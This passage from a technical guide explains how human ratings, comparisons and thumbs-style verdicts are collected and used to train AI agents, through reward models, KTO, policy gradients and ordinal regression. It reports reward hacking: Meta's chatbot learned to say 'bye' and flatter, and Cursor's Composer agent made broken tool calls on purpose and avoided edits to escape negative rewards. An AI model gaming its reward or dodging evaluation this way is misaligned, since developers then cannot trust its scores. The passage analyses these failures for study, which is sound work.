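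Kreutzer and colleagues attribute this advantage to the reliability of the ratings, but their control experiment suggests another cause. They also trained reward models on artificial feedback, which a program computed from the references without human noise. The model trained on artificial ratings still did better than the one trained on artificial comparisons, with a correlation of 0.26 versus 0.13 and a BLEU score of 28.2 versus 27.8. A likely reason is that 800 translations give 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons.

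Better agreement also made little difference to the translations. When the researchers kept only the eight most self-consistent raters, alpha between raters rose to 0.51, but BLEU stayed at 28.1. In addition to the human ratings, the reward models learned from 90,000 translations that a program had scored.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether rating responses and comparing them in pairs lead to the same preferences. Thirteen crowd workers rated 1,000 chatbot responses, and another 13 compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. Preferences derived from the ratings matched the direct comparisons for 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each of the three answers occurred. The two formats gave opposite preferences for 14% of pairs. For the remaining 45%, one format gave a tie and the other did not.

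Much of this mismatch may come from using different people rather than a different format. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, agree 63% of the time. The format may still matter, because the ratings and comparisons behind the 63% figure each combine several workers' answers, which should make agreement easier.

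The format had a clearer effect on evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a chatbot. They measured how often people preferred the picks to another model's responses. When people compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained model. A developer who trains and evaluates with comparisons could therefore overestimate how much she has improved her system.

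In the painting study, Zhao and colleagues had the same specialists use both formats, so differences between people can't explain a gap between the formats. Kendall's W, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly several raters rank the same items, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But each specialist judged each painting about 24 times in comparisons and only once in ratings, so more of the noise averaged out in the comparisons. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences on the same pairs, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings.

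Practice may explain part of the remaining gap. The specialists made their comparisons at least two days after their ratings, when they already knew the paintings. Checco and Demartini found this kind of order effect among their crowd workers, who tended to prefer the ranking from the method they had used last.

The comparisons took the specialists about 108 hours and the ratings about 7. Rankings from three specialists' ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the full panel of five, while rankings from one specialist's comparisons reached 0.86. These figures aren't fully comparable, since three people make up most of a panel of five and each format had its own panel ranking. But the three specialists together needed about 1.4 hours for their ratings, and the single specialist needed about 7 for the comparisons.

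The studies reach different conclusions largely because they measured different things. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement on single judgements of translations chosen to differ in quality, which a five-point scale can distinguish. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement on rankings of 50 paintings, where five levels leave many ties and repeated comparisons can separate paintings of similar rank. Bansal and colleagues compared responses from a single chatbot, and found that ratings and comparisons contradicted each other mainly on pairs that were close in quality. Standardised ratings are therefore a sensible default for agent runs that differ clearly, and developers can reserve comparisons for runs of similar quality.

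### When several ratings are defensible

Suppose an agent buys the last seat on an evening flight for $200 more than the original fare, without asking the traveller first. A careful annotator asked whether this was right may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If annotators must choose one answer, the data reflect both their opinions and how they tend to choose when both answers seem reasonable. For example, if 60% of annotators accept only "yes" and 40% accept either answer, the share of "yes" verdicts can be anything from 60% to 100%.

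Guerdan and colleagues recommend response sets, in which annotators tick every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option records the same information if the instructions reserve it for cases where both answers are defensible. They prove that, even when annotators make no mistakes, forced choices are enough to recover which answers annotators consider reasonable only if the options cover every possible response set.

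Guerdan and colleagues focus mainly on LLM judges, which developers often select by how well they agree with human ratings. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial LLMs, they found that judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In simulations from an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), one rating per item with a full set of options led to judges as good as those from three ratings per item without the full set. An agent developer who checks an automatic judge against human verdicts faces the same risk of picking a worse judge, although the experiments did not involve agent runs.

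Raters should have separate options for "maybe" and "cannot tell". "Maybe" suits the annotator who has all the facts about the $200 decision and sees both sides, while "cannot tell" suits a traveller who can't see the refund status. If raters answer "maybe", the developer's instructions or spending policy are unclear. If they answer "cannot tell", she should show them more evidence or ask someone else. If she offers only "yes" and "no", a traveller who doesn't know will probably trust the agent's summary and answer "yes".

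When raters compare two runs, "both good" and "both bad" are more useful options than a single "no preference", which hides whether either run was acceptable. Some raters also use ties to avoid hard decisions. Each specialist in the painting study called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs a tie, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. A developer can find such raters by comparing tie rates across people who judged similar pairs.

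### How many raters to ask

If r is the reliability of one rater's score, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters as

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the alphas from the translation study are treated as r, a developer would need roughly 14 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 at the raw alpha of 0.23, 11 at the standardised alpha of 0.28, and 4 at the alpha of 0.51 among the most consistent raters. It can therefore help to show annotators some runs twice and drop the annotators who contradict themselves. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't hold for travellers who all believe the same false summary. Averaging also hides real differences of opinion, which can exist even among specialists.

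A developer who needs only the agent's average score should spread her ratings over as many runs as possible. Let σ_q² be the variance in quality between runs and σ_e² the variance of the noise in one rating. If she buys N ratings and gives each run k of them, the variance of the estimated average is

(kσ_q² + σ_e²) / N

which is smallest at k = 1. However, single ratings reveal nothing about agreement between raters, and training or checking a judge requires reliable scores for individual runs. She can have one annotator rate most runs and several rate a random tenth, then use the shared runs to spot lenient raters and unclear instructions.

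## Training an agent on yes-or-no verdicts

To train an agent on yes-or-no verdicts, the developer has to use them to change the model's parameters so that the agent repeats what people approved and avoids what they rejected. The four common ways to do this differ mainly in how they use the rejected runs and the runs that nobody rated.

### Keeping only the approved runs

In the simplest method, the developer runs the agent on many tasks, collects a verdict on each run, and fine-tunes the model only on the approved runs. Fine-tuning here raises the probability of each action in those runs, given what the agent had seen up to that point.

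Suppose a rebooking agent files the refund claim in 60% of its runs. Travellers approve 95% of those runs, but they also approve 80% of the runs without a claim, because most of them read only the summary. Approved runs with a claim make up 57% of all runs, and approved runs without one 32%. If the developer trains the model on the approved runs, the claim appears in 64% of the training data (57 out of 89). If the model learns to reproduce that data, one round of training raises its filing rate to 64%. Training on the verdicts of a specialist who rejects every run without a claim would raise it to 100%. If travellers approved both kinds of run equally often, the rate would stay at 60% however many verdicts the developer collected.

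Training an agent to imitate only the accepted runs is stable and easy to do, but it gives the agent no examples of what to avoid.

### Rewards of +1 and −1

A policy-gradient update uses both kinds of verdict. The developer sets the reward r to +1 for an approved run and −1 for a rejected one, and changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = η (r − b) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where η is the step size, b is a baseline, and the sum covers all steps t of the run. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make action aₜ more likely. A positive r − b moves them in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

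The baseline is usually the average reward. Travellers in the example approve 89% of runs, so the average is 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. Subtracting it gives an approved run a weight of 0.22 and a rejected run a weight of −1.78. One rejection therefore moves the policy about eight times as far as one approval, which is reasonable because rejections are rarer and so more informative. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged but reduces the noise, because the many routine approvals now move the parameters much less.

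All 12 steps of the flight run receive the same weight. If a specialist rejects the run, the update makes both the correct flight search and the failure to file the refund less likely. The difference between the good step and the bad one emerges only over many runs, because good searches also occur in approved runs.

### A classifier as reward model

Both methods above need a verdict for every run they learn from. A developer with few verdicts can instead train a classifier to predict the probability p that a person would approve a run. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is −log p for each approved run and −log(1 − p) for each rejected one. The developer then uses p as the reward for runs that nobody has rated.

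Although each verdict is a yes or no, p can take any value between 0 and 1. If the classifier distinguishes the two kinds of rebooking, it will give 0.95 to those with a refund claim and 0.80 to those without. Pooling verdicts on similar runs produces a grade, much as the share of approvals from several raters does for a single run. But the classifier will use anything that predicts approval. If a cheerful closing sentence raises approval by 20 percentage points and the refund claim raises it by 15, the cheerful sentence adds more to the reward.

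### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Many methods for training language models on human feedback need pairs of outputs for the same request, with a person's choice of the better one. A deployed agent rarely produces such pairs, because a traveller with a cancelled flight, for example, sees only one run. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that learns from single outputs labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

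The method starts from the quantity

r = log ( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

and gives each example a value v:

- v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the output is desirable
- v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the output is undesirable

The loss is the average of λ_y − v over all examples. The symbols have the following meanings.

- x is the request and y is the output, such as a chatbot's response or an agent's run.
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training.
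- r measures how much more likely training has made this output. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.69 if the output has become twice as likely.
- z₀ is the reference point, the average of r over the outputs that the model in training now produces. This average is known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.
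- β sets how quickly the curve flattens, with 0.1 as the usual value.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights of desirable and undesirable examples, and λ_y is whichever of the two applies. It only keeps the loss from becoming negative.

Training lowers the loss by pushing r above z₀ for desirable outputs and below z₀ for undesirable ones. If the model raises the probability of approved outputs by drifting away from π_ref in general, the reference point z₀ rises too and the gain disappears. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each request in a batch with the output to a different request, and they replace negative estimates with zero.

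The strength of the update depends on the slope of the sigmoid, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z = β(r − z₀). For a desirable example, the derivative of the loss with respect to r is −λ_D β times this slope. The slope is the same for z and −z.

| Distance from the reference point, z | Slope | Share of the largest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 18% |
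| 5 | 0.007 | 3% |

The method learns little from an approved output with z = 3, which has already become much more likely. It also learns little from an approved output with z = −3, which has become much less likely despite its label. That label may be a mistake, such as a click on the wrong thumb. The example may also be correct but difficult, and one that the model needs. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the method can then learn too little, and they suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data.

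This protection works only against isolated errors. At the start of training, r is 0 for every output, so every example gets the full update. A wrong label loses influence only if other examples push its output the other way. When most travellers approve runs that have a confident summary but no refund claim, their labels push in the same direction, so none of them loses influence.

Long runs can also reach the flat part of the curve early, because r adds up over all tokens (the word fragments a model writes). With β = 0.1 and z₀ near 0, z reaches 3 when r is 30. In a run of 3,000 tokens, this happens once training has made each token about 1% more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested single responses, so their value of β may not work for training on runs.

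The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that λ_D times the number of desirable examples be 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. With 930 approved and 70 rejected runs and λ_D = 1, λ_U should be between about 9 and 13. They advise giving the undesirable examples more total weight when avoiding bad outputs matters most, which would suit an agent that spends a customer's money.

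### How unpaired verdicts compare with pairs

KTO is usually compared with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs by raising r for the preferred output above r for the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of 1 to 30 billion parameters with both methods and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compare the responses with reference answers. When the models had no other training after pretraining, KTO was significantly better than DPO for two of the three Llama models. The two methods did not differ significantly for the smaller Pythia models.

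A second test trained a version of the model Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated preferences. The model scored 40.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. Using KTO with only one output from each pair still gave a score of 50.0. In a third test, on human preferences, KTO with one output per request used 72% less data than DPO and won 63% of comparisons against reference answers, while DPO won 60%. Each figure had a margin of error of almost four percentage points, so that result shows only that the unpaired data did about as well.

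These experiments show that a training method can work without pairs, but they don't show that a thumbs button collects equally good data. The researchers made their labels by splitting pairs, calling the preferred output desirable and the other undesirable, even if both were good or both were bad. A person who gives a thumbs up instead judges the output against a personal threshold, often with less care.

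Part of the success may not depend on KTO's formula. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a policy-gradient method with fixed rewards of +1 and −1 and no reward model. It matched DPO for every model except the largest, though it was sensitive to its settings.

Later work has extended KTO to other areas. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts it to models that generate images by gradually removing noise, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) does the same for models that generate text this way.

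Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to work better when preferences are consistent and have little noise, and KTO to work better when raters contradict each other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer output A and 40% prefer B. With β = 0.1, their theorem implies that the best policy under DPO still produces B more often than A if the original model was more than 58 times as likely to produce B, since (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58. KTO with equal weights moves the model towards A.

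Following the majority helps when the minority is wrong. But if a developer pools 95 approvals from travellers with 5 rejections from specialists and weights every verdict equally, training moves the agent towards the travellers' view.

### Learning from signals during play

Researchers trained agents on human verdicts before LLMs existed. TAMER, introduced by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in 2009, and the later COACH both use a trainer's live signals, but the agent learns only one task. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) extended the idea to an agent that has to follow new written instructions.

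Suhr and Artzi's agent was a small neural network, not an LLM. It played CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower collect matching cards in a 3D world. Paid crowd workers played the leader, typing instructions and watching the agent carry them out. They could press a positive or negative button at any time. Suhr and Artzi turned the button presses into rewards in three steps.

1. They shifted each press back by 0.2 seconds to allow for reaction time and assigned it to the action then in progress.
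2. They added up the presses for each action and kept only the sign, so the reward was +1 or −1. This covered 63% of actions.
3. They gave an action without a reward the reward of the next action that had one, looking up to eight actions ahead. With some exceptions for known errors, this raised coverage to 82%. About 7% of the rewards were wrong both before and after this step.

The agent then trained from scratch on all data collected so far, including the initial human demonstrations, using a policy-gradient update. The update weighted each example from earlier rounds by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, capped at 1. If training has reduced a bad action's probability from 50% to 5%, its weight falls to 0.1. Without this weight, negative rewards can produce ever larger updates as an action becomes rare.

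Over 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Crowd workers judged correctness afterwards on a sample from each round, so these percentages don't come from the button presses that trained the agent.

People also learn to give instructions that the agent can follow. To measure this, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last versions of the agent side by side without telling users which one they had. The first version now reached 70.4% and the last 83.6%. Better instructions therefore explain about a fifth of the total improvement, and training accounts for the remaining 13 points.

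A shorter, five-round experiment compared variants of the method. In the fourth round, an agent trained without the negative signals reached 76.8%, compared with 81.0% for the full method, which is direct evidence that discarding rejected behaviour makes the agent perform worse. Spreading rewards to earlier actions helped in the third round (80.3% against 78.1%), but the version without this step soon caught up. An agent that started with a quarter of the demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, although users rated only 2% of its first-round games positively.

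The leader in this game could see every move and knew what she had asked for, so her verdicts were mostly valid, whereas the traveller sees only a summary. Even in the game, one type of error, taking inefficient routes, was as common at the end as at the start, perhaps because leaders approved of any route that reached the right card.

### Meta's training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Meta AI users can press and hold a response to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of responses. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later, and the association was slightly stronger than for thumbs up.

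They trained a classifier on a million examples, 10% of them with a heart, to predict whether a response would get one. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, although in nearly all of these cases the user had not reacted. The classifier therefore predicts who presses the heart and when, as well as how good the response is.

The classifier's average score predicted the rate of hearts in live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The researchers then used the classifier as a reward model alongside two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

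| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million responses to 1,280. The 95% interval for the moderate version runs from +0.7% to +18.7%. Han and colleagues computed it as if all prompts were independent, but some come from the same user, so the true interval is probably wider.

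The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The two trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Users often give a heart as they leave, and responses with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. Training made the chatbot say "bye" more often, an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

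The classifier also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely like being refused. Removing such examples from the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias, but safety scores still fell in both trained versions. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, which it withdrew.

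Han and colleagues found that the heart and helpfulness scores were positively correlated, so the fall in helpfulness doesn't prove that users and annotators want opposite things. They attribute the fall to competition between rewards within a fixed amount of training. But a developer who had looked only at hearts would have chosen the version with the worst helpfulness score, while the researchers preferred the moderate version.

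### Cursor's training on accepted and rejected work

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab's model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab makes one suggestion at a time and is not an agent, but it shows how the rewards assigned to accepted and rejected suggestions affect a model's behaviour.

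Tab can also choose to suggest nothing. In a simplified example from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Rewards of +1 and −1 would move this threshold to 50%. When a model has to act, the choice of the two numbers hardly matters, but once it can abstain, they decide how sure it should be before it acts.

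The policy-gradient formula is accurate only for actions that the current model took. Cursor therefore deployed new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users benefited mainly from fewer unwanted suggestions.

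This kind of training also needs a definition of rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an outside reconstruction of it, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs automatic tests to check that the agent has not got worse. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The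 improvements are small, and the company measured them itself and reported no margins of error, but they come from real users of an agent.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two side effects, both of which arose because the agent could avoid a verdict.

- The company originally discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the agent began to make broken tool calls on purpose, since these never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
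- Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so an agent that asked a question instead of making a risky edit could not lose reward for bad code. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. With rewards of +1 and −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so the agent does better with any action that leads to no verdict and a reward of 0. Showing no suggestion is often the right choice for an autocomplete feature, but an agent that has accepted a job should not be able to escape a bad score by leaving it undone. A developer should therefore decide in advance what score an unfinished or unrated run receives.

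### Telling the agent that it failed

A verdict can also help without any training. If someone tells the agent during the task that its attempt failed, the message becomes part of the text the model reads, and the agent can try again. The model's parameters stay the same, so the next user's agent doesn't benefit.

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, measured how much such messages help. They gave models up to five attempts at each task, either independently or with the model shown its earlier attempts and feedback on each. The simplest feedback in the coding tasks was only a notice that the solution had failed hidden tests and a request to revise it. The verdicts came from automatic tests for the coding tasks and LLM graders for the others, not from people. Each attempt was a single answer, not a run with tools.

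On two sets of coding problems, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, the bare failure message raised the success rate of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 by 17 to 26 percentage points compared with five independent attempts. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash changed by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet's ability to work out on its own why its code failed. In the coding experiments, 48% of Qwen's revised attempts were exact copies of the previous one, while Sonnet never resubmitted the same code.

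On DKR, a set of tasks that require reasoning with specialist knowledge, the bare message raised the success rate by only about 1 point on average across six models. One of these tasks asks for a podcast review that meets 18 separate requirements, and a verdict of "failed" doesn't show which ones the model missed. A program, by contrast, either runs correctly or doesn't, and a good programmer can trace the fault. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that five models failed at first and counted how many a later attempt fixed.

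| What the model received | Failed requirements fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| A failure message | 34.4% |
| A critique by an LLM that did not know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by an LLM that knew the criteria | 73.8% |

The third row shows that a written critique helps no more than a verdict unless the critic knows what the task requires. There were only 30 DKR tasks per model, but the difference between the last row and the others is large. Models in the last condition had an advantage, because critiques based on the grading criteria can reveal part of what the grader is looking for.

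Human verdicts would add another problem, because a mistaken approval would end the attempts too early. In these experiments the model stopped as soon as the grader passed its answer. The traveller who believes the agent's summary would therefore stop it before it filed the refund. If a specialist told the agent only that it had failed, it might check the refund, but it might also cancel the correct flight or buy a second ticket. She could type "You forgot the refund" just as quickly, and the agent would then have no reason to change the flight.

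## Training an agent on graded ratings

A graded rating provides more information for training than a pass or fail, but the developer has to decide how to turn the grades into a reward. Suppose the rebooking agent attempts the same task five times in a test environment, and a travel specialist rates each run using the anchors for rebooking tasks.

| Run | What the agent did | Stars |
|---|---|---|
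| A | Everything, with nothing to improve | 5 |
| B | Everything, with nothing to improve, on another airline | 5 |
| C | Everything, but with a confusing summary | 4 |
| D | Got the traveller there in time, but never filed the refund claim | 2 |
| E | Bought a ticket for the wrong day | 1 |

The developer could use the stars directly as rewards. To score runs that nobody has rated, she needs a reward model, which she can train on these ratings in several ways.

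### Predicting the number of stars

Regression trains the reward model to predict the rating itself. If rᵢ is the prediction for run i and yᵢ is its rating, training minimises the mean squared error

L = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − yᵢ)²

A model that can't tell the five runs apart gets its lowest error, 2.64, by predicting their mean rating of 3.4 stars for every run. The specialist gave no run three stars, so this prediction doesn't describe any of them. As the model learns to recognise a feature such as the refund claim, its predictions move towards the average rating of runs that share that feature.

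When ratings are skewed, a model can have a small error without learning much. In the earlier example, where 70% of runs got five stars and 7% got one, a model that always predicts the mean of 4.38 has a mean squared error of only 1.36. The one-star runs cause 59% of that error, so recognising them would reduce it a lot. But if the model has seen few one-star runs, or if they look like good runs, its predictions for them stay close to 4.38.

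Predicting an average rating is fine in itself. If 80% of raters give a type of run five stars and the rest give it two, the correct expected reward is 4.4. The developer makes a mistake only if she reads 4.4 as "nearly perfect", since a fifth of the raters gave two stars.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used regression on single chatbot responses. About 1,000 annotators scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the final dataset has 21,362 responses. The coherence scores leave a model little to learn because they are skewed toward the top of the scale, with an average of 3.64. Always predicting the average score gives an error of 0.42 for coherence, compared with 1.61 for helpfulness.

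At least three people scored each response, and the researchers and their vendor discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Part of this rise results from the selection itself, because the researchers kept the three annotations closest to each other and dropped responses on which annotators still differed by more than two points.

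A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better of two responses a higher score. The same model scored 66.1% when trained on the original *HelpSteer* (2023), which had only one annotator per response. HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger and more varied models, so better ratings may explain only part of the gain.

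### Ordinal regression

Like averaging stars, regression assumes equal steps between levels. Ordinal regression uses only their order and learns the size of the steps from the data. It is a form of the latent-quality model, with the reward model's output r as the estimate of a run's quality:

P(rating ≤ k) = σ(τₖ − r)

Here σ is the sigmoid, and τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄ are four cut-offs learned together with the reward model. The probability of exactly k stars is σ(τₖ − r) − σ(τₖ₋₁ − r), where τ₀ = −∞ and τ₅ = +∞. The loss for each run is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the actual rating.

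Suppose training produces the cut-offs −2, 0, 1 and 3, and r = −1 for run D. The model then assigns a probability of 27% to one star, 46% to two, 15% to three, 10% to four and 2% to five. The specialist gave run D two stars, which adds −log 0.46 = 0.77 to the loss.

A cut-off τₖ is the quality at which a run has an even chance of getting more than k stars. Since τ₃ = 1, a run with r = 1 gets four or five stars half of the time. The gap between two neighbouring cut-offs is the range of quality that a level covers. Here the two-star level covers 2 units and the three-star level covers 1, so a run needs a smaller improvement to cross the three-star level. Only the differences between these values matter, because adding the same number to r and to every cut-off leaves every probability unchanged.

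Five ratings are far too few to estimate four cut-offs, especially as no run got three stars. A developer with few human ratings can use a model with fewer unknowns. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits an ordinal model to human ratings with an LLM judge's score as an input, so the human ratings are needed only to estimate the cut-offs and a few coefficients.

### Turning ratings into pairs

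The five rated runs form ten pairs. Runs A and B tie, which leaves nine pairs with a better and a worse run. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice for comparisons, run i beats run j with probability σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), so the loss is −log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

This plain version treats A's win over C the same as A's win over E, although the ratings differ by one star in one case and by four in the other. There are two common ways to include the difference m:

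- a margin, with the loss −log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ − m)
- scaling, with the loss −m log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes two rewards apart when they already differ by 2.

| Loss | A over C (m = 1) | A over E (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Scaled | 0.12 | 0.48 |

A margin of m makes training push the two rewards apart strongly until they differ by more than m. Scaling the loss by m has the same effect as showing the model the pair m times, and sets no target for the difference.

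*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of human feedback on the same chatbot responses, ratings of each response and choices between two responses. Annotators first rated both responses to a request, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of data.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
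|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then scaled comparisons | 93.7 |

The 0.3-point difference between regression and scaled comparisons could easily be due to chance. Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well, as long as training used the strength of each preference, and combining them gave the best result. But RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, so it doesn't measure how well regression predicts an absolute score.

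These comparisons came directly from annotators. In early experiments, the researchers converted ratings into comparisons instead and got worse Bradley–Terry models, though they report no figures. Tied ratings are one likely reason. Wang, Dong and colleagues had earlier made the same conversion to train a chatbot, and dropping pairs with equal helpfulness scores removed roughly 29% of the pairs. Yet when annotators compared the responses in such pairs directly, they showed an overall preference in 45.5% of them. Some of these preferences are due to chance, since three people choosing at random all pick the same response a quarter of the time.

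Margins and scaling weights also require someone to choose the numbers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid this by applying ordinal regression to comparisons. They replace r with the difference rᵢ − rⱼ and learn cut-offs between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". They also penalize large cut-offs, because otherwise a model that gets every training example right could keep lowering its loss by scaling up the rewards and cut-offs together.

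Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on comparisons from HelpSteer2 and from its successor HelpSteer3, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents as covering diverse tasks and languages. The three models, two datasets and two benchmarks give 12 combinations. Ordinal regression with symmetric cut-offs had the best overall score in seven of them, and at least one method with hand-picked numbers beat it in the other five. It therefore improves results on average, but not reliably.

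The cut-offs have to be part of training. On 448 held-out comparisons, the ordinal model predicted the strength of preference to within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers instead added cut-offs to reward models that were already trained, the best one did so 48.7% of the time.

### Cutting the scale in two

Some training methods, such as KTO, need binary labels. Binarisation turns graded ratings into these, here by counting four or five stars as a pass. The next table shows how this affects a policy-gradient update. As before, a pass earns +1 and a fail −1, and the baseline is the average reward.

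| Run | Stars | Stars minus baseline | Verdict | Verdict reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1.6 | pass | +0.8 |
| B | 5 | +1.6 | pass | +0.8 |
| C | 4 | +0.6 | pass | +0.8 |
| D | 2 | −1.4 | fail | −1.2 |
| E | 1 | −2.4 | fail | −1.2 |

After the cut to binary ratings, only six of the nine pairs that the stars ranked are still ranked. The agent gets no more reward for a clear summary than for a confusing one, or for a run that nearly succeeded than for one that failed badly. Losing the distinction between failures is serious early in training, when most runs fail.

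A developer who wants the probability of a pass can keep more of the information in the ratings by first training an ordinal model on all five levels. The probability of at least four stars is then σ(r − τ₃). With the cut-offs above, run D has a 12% chance of passing. If run E has r = −3, its chance is 2%, so the reward still distinguishes a near miss from a much worse failure.

### Separate scores for separate attributes

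The specialist could also give one score for completing the task and another for explaining what happened. Suppose run C gets 5 for completion and 2 for explanation, while run D gets 2 and 5. To train the agent on a single reward, the developer has to choose a weight w:

reward = w × completion + (1 − w) × explanation

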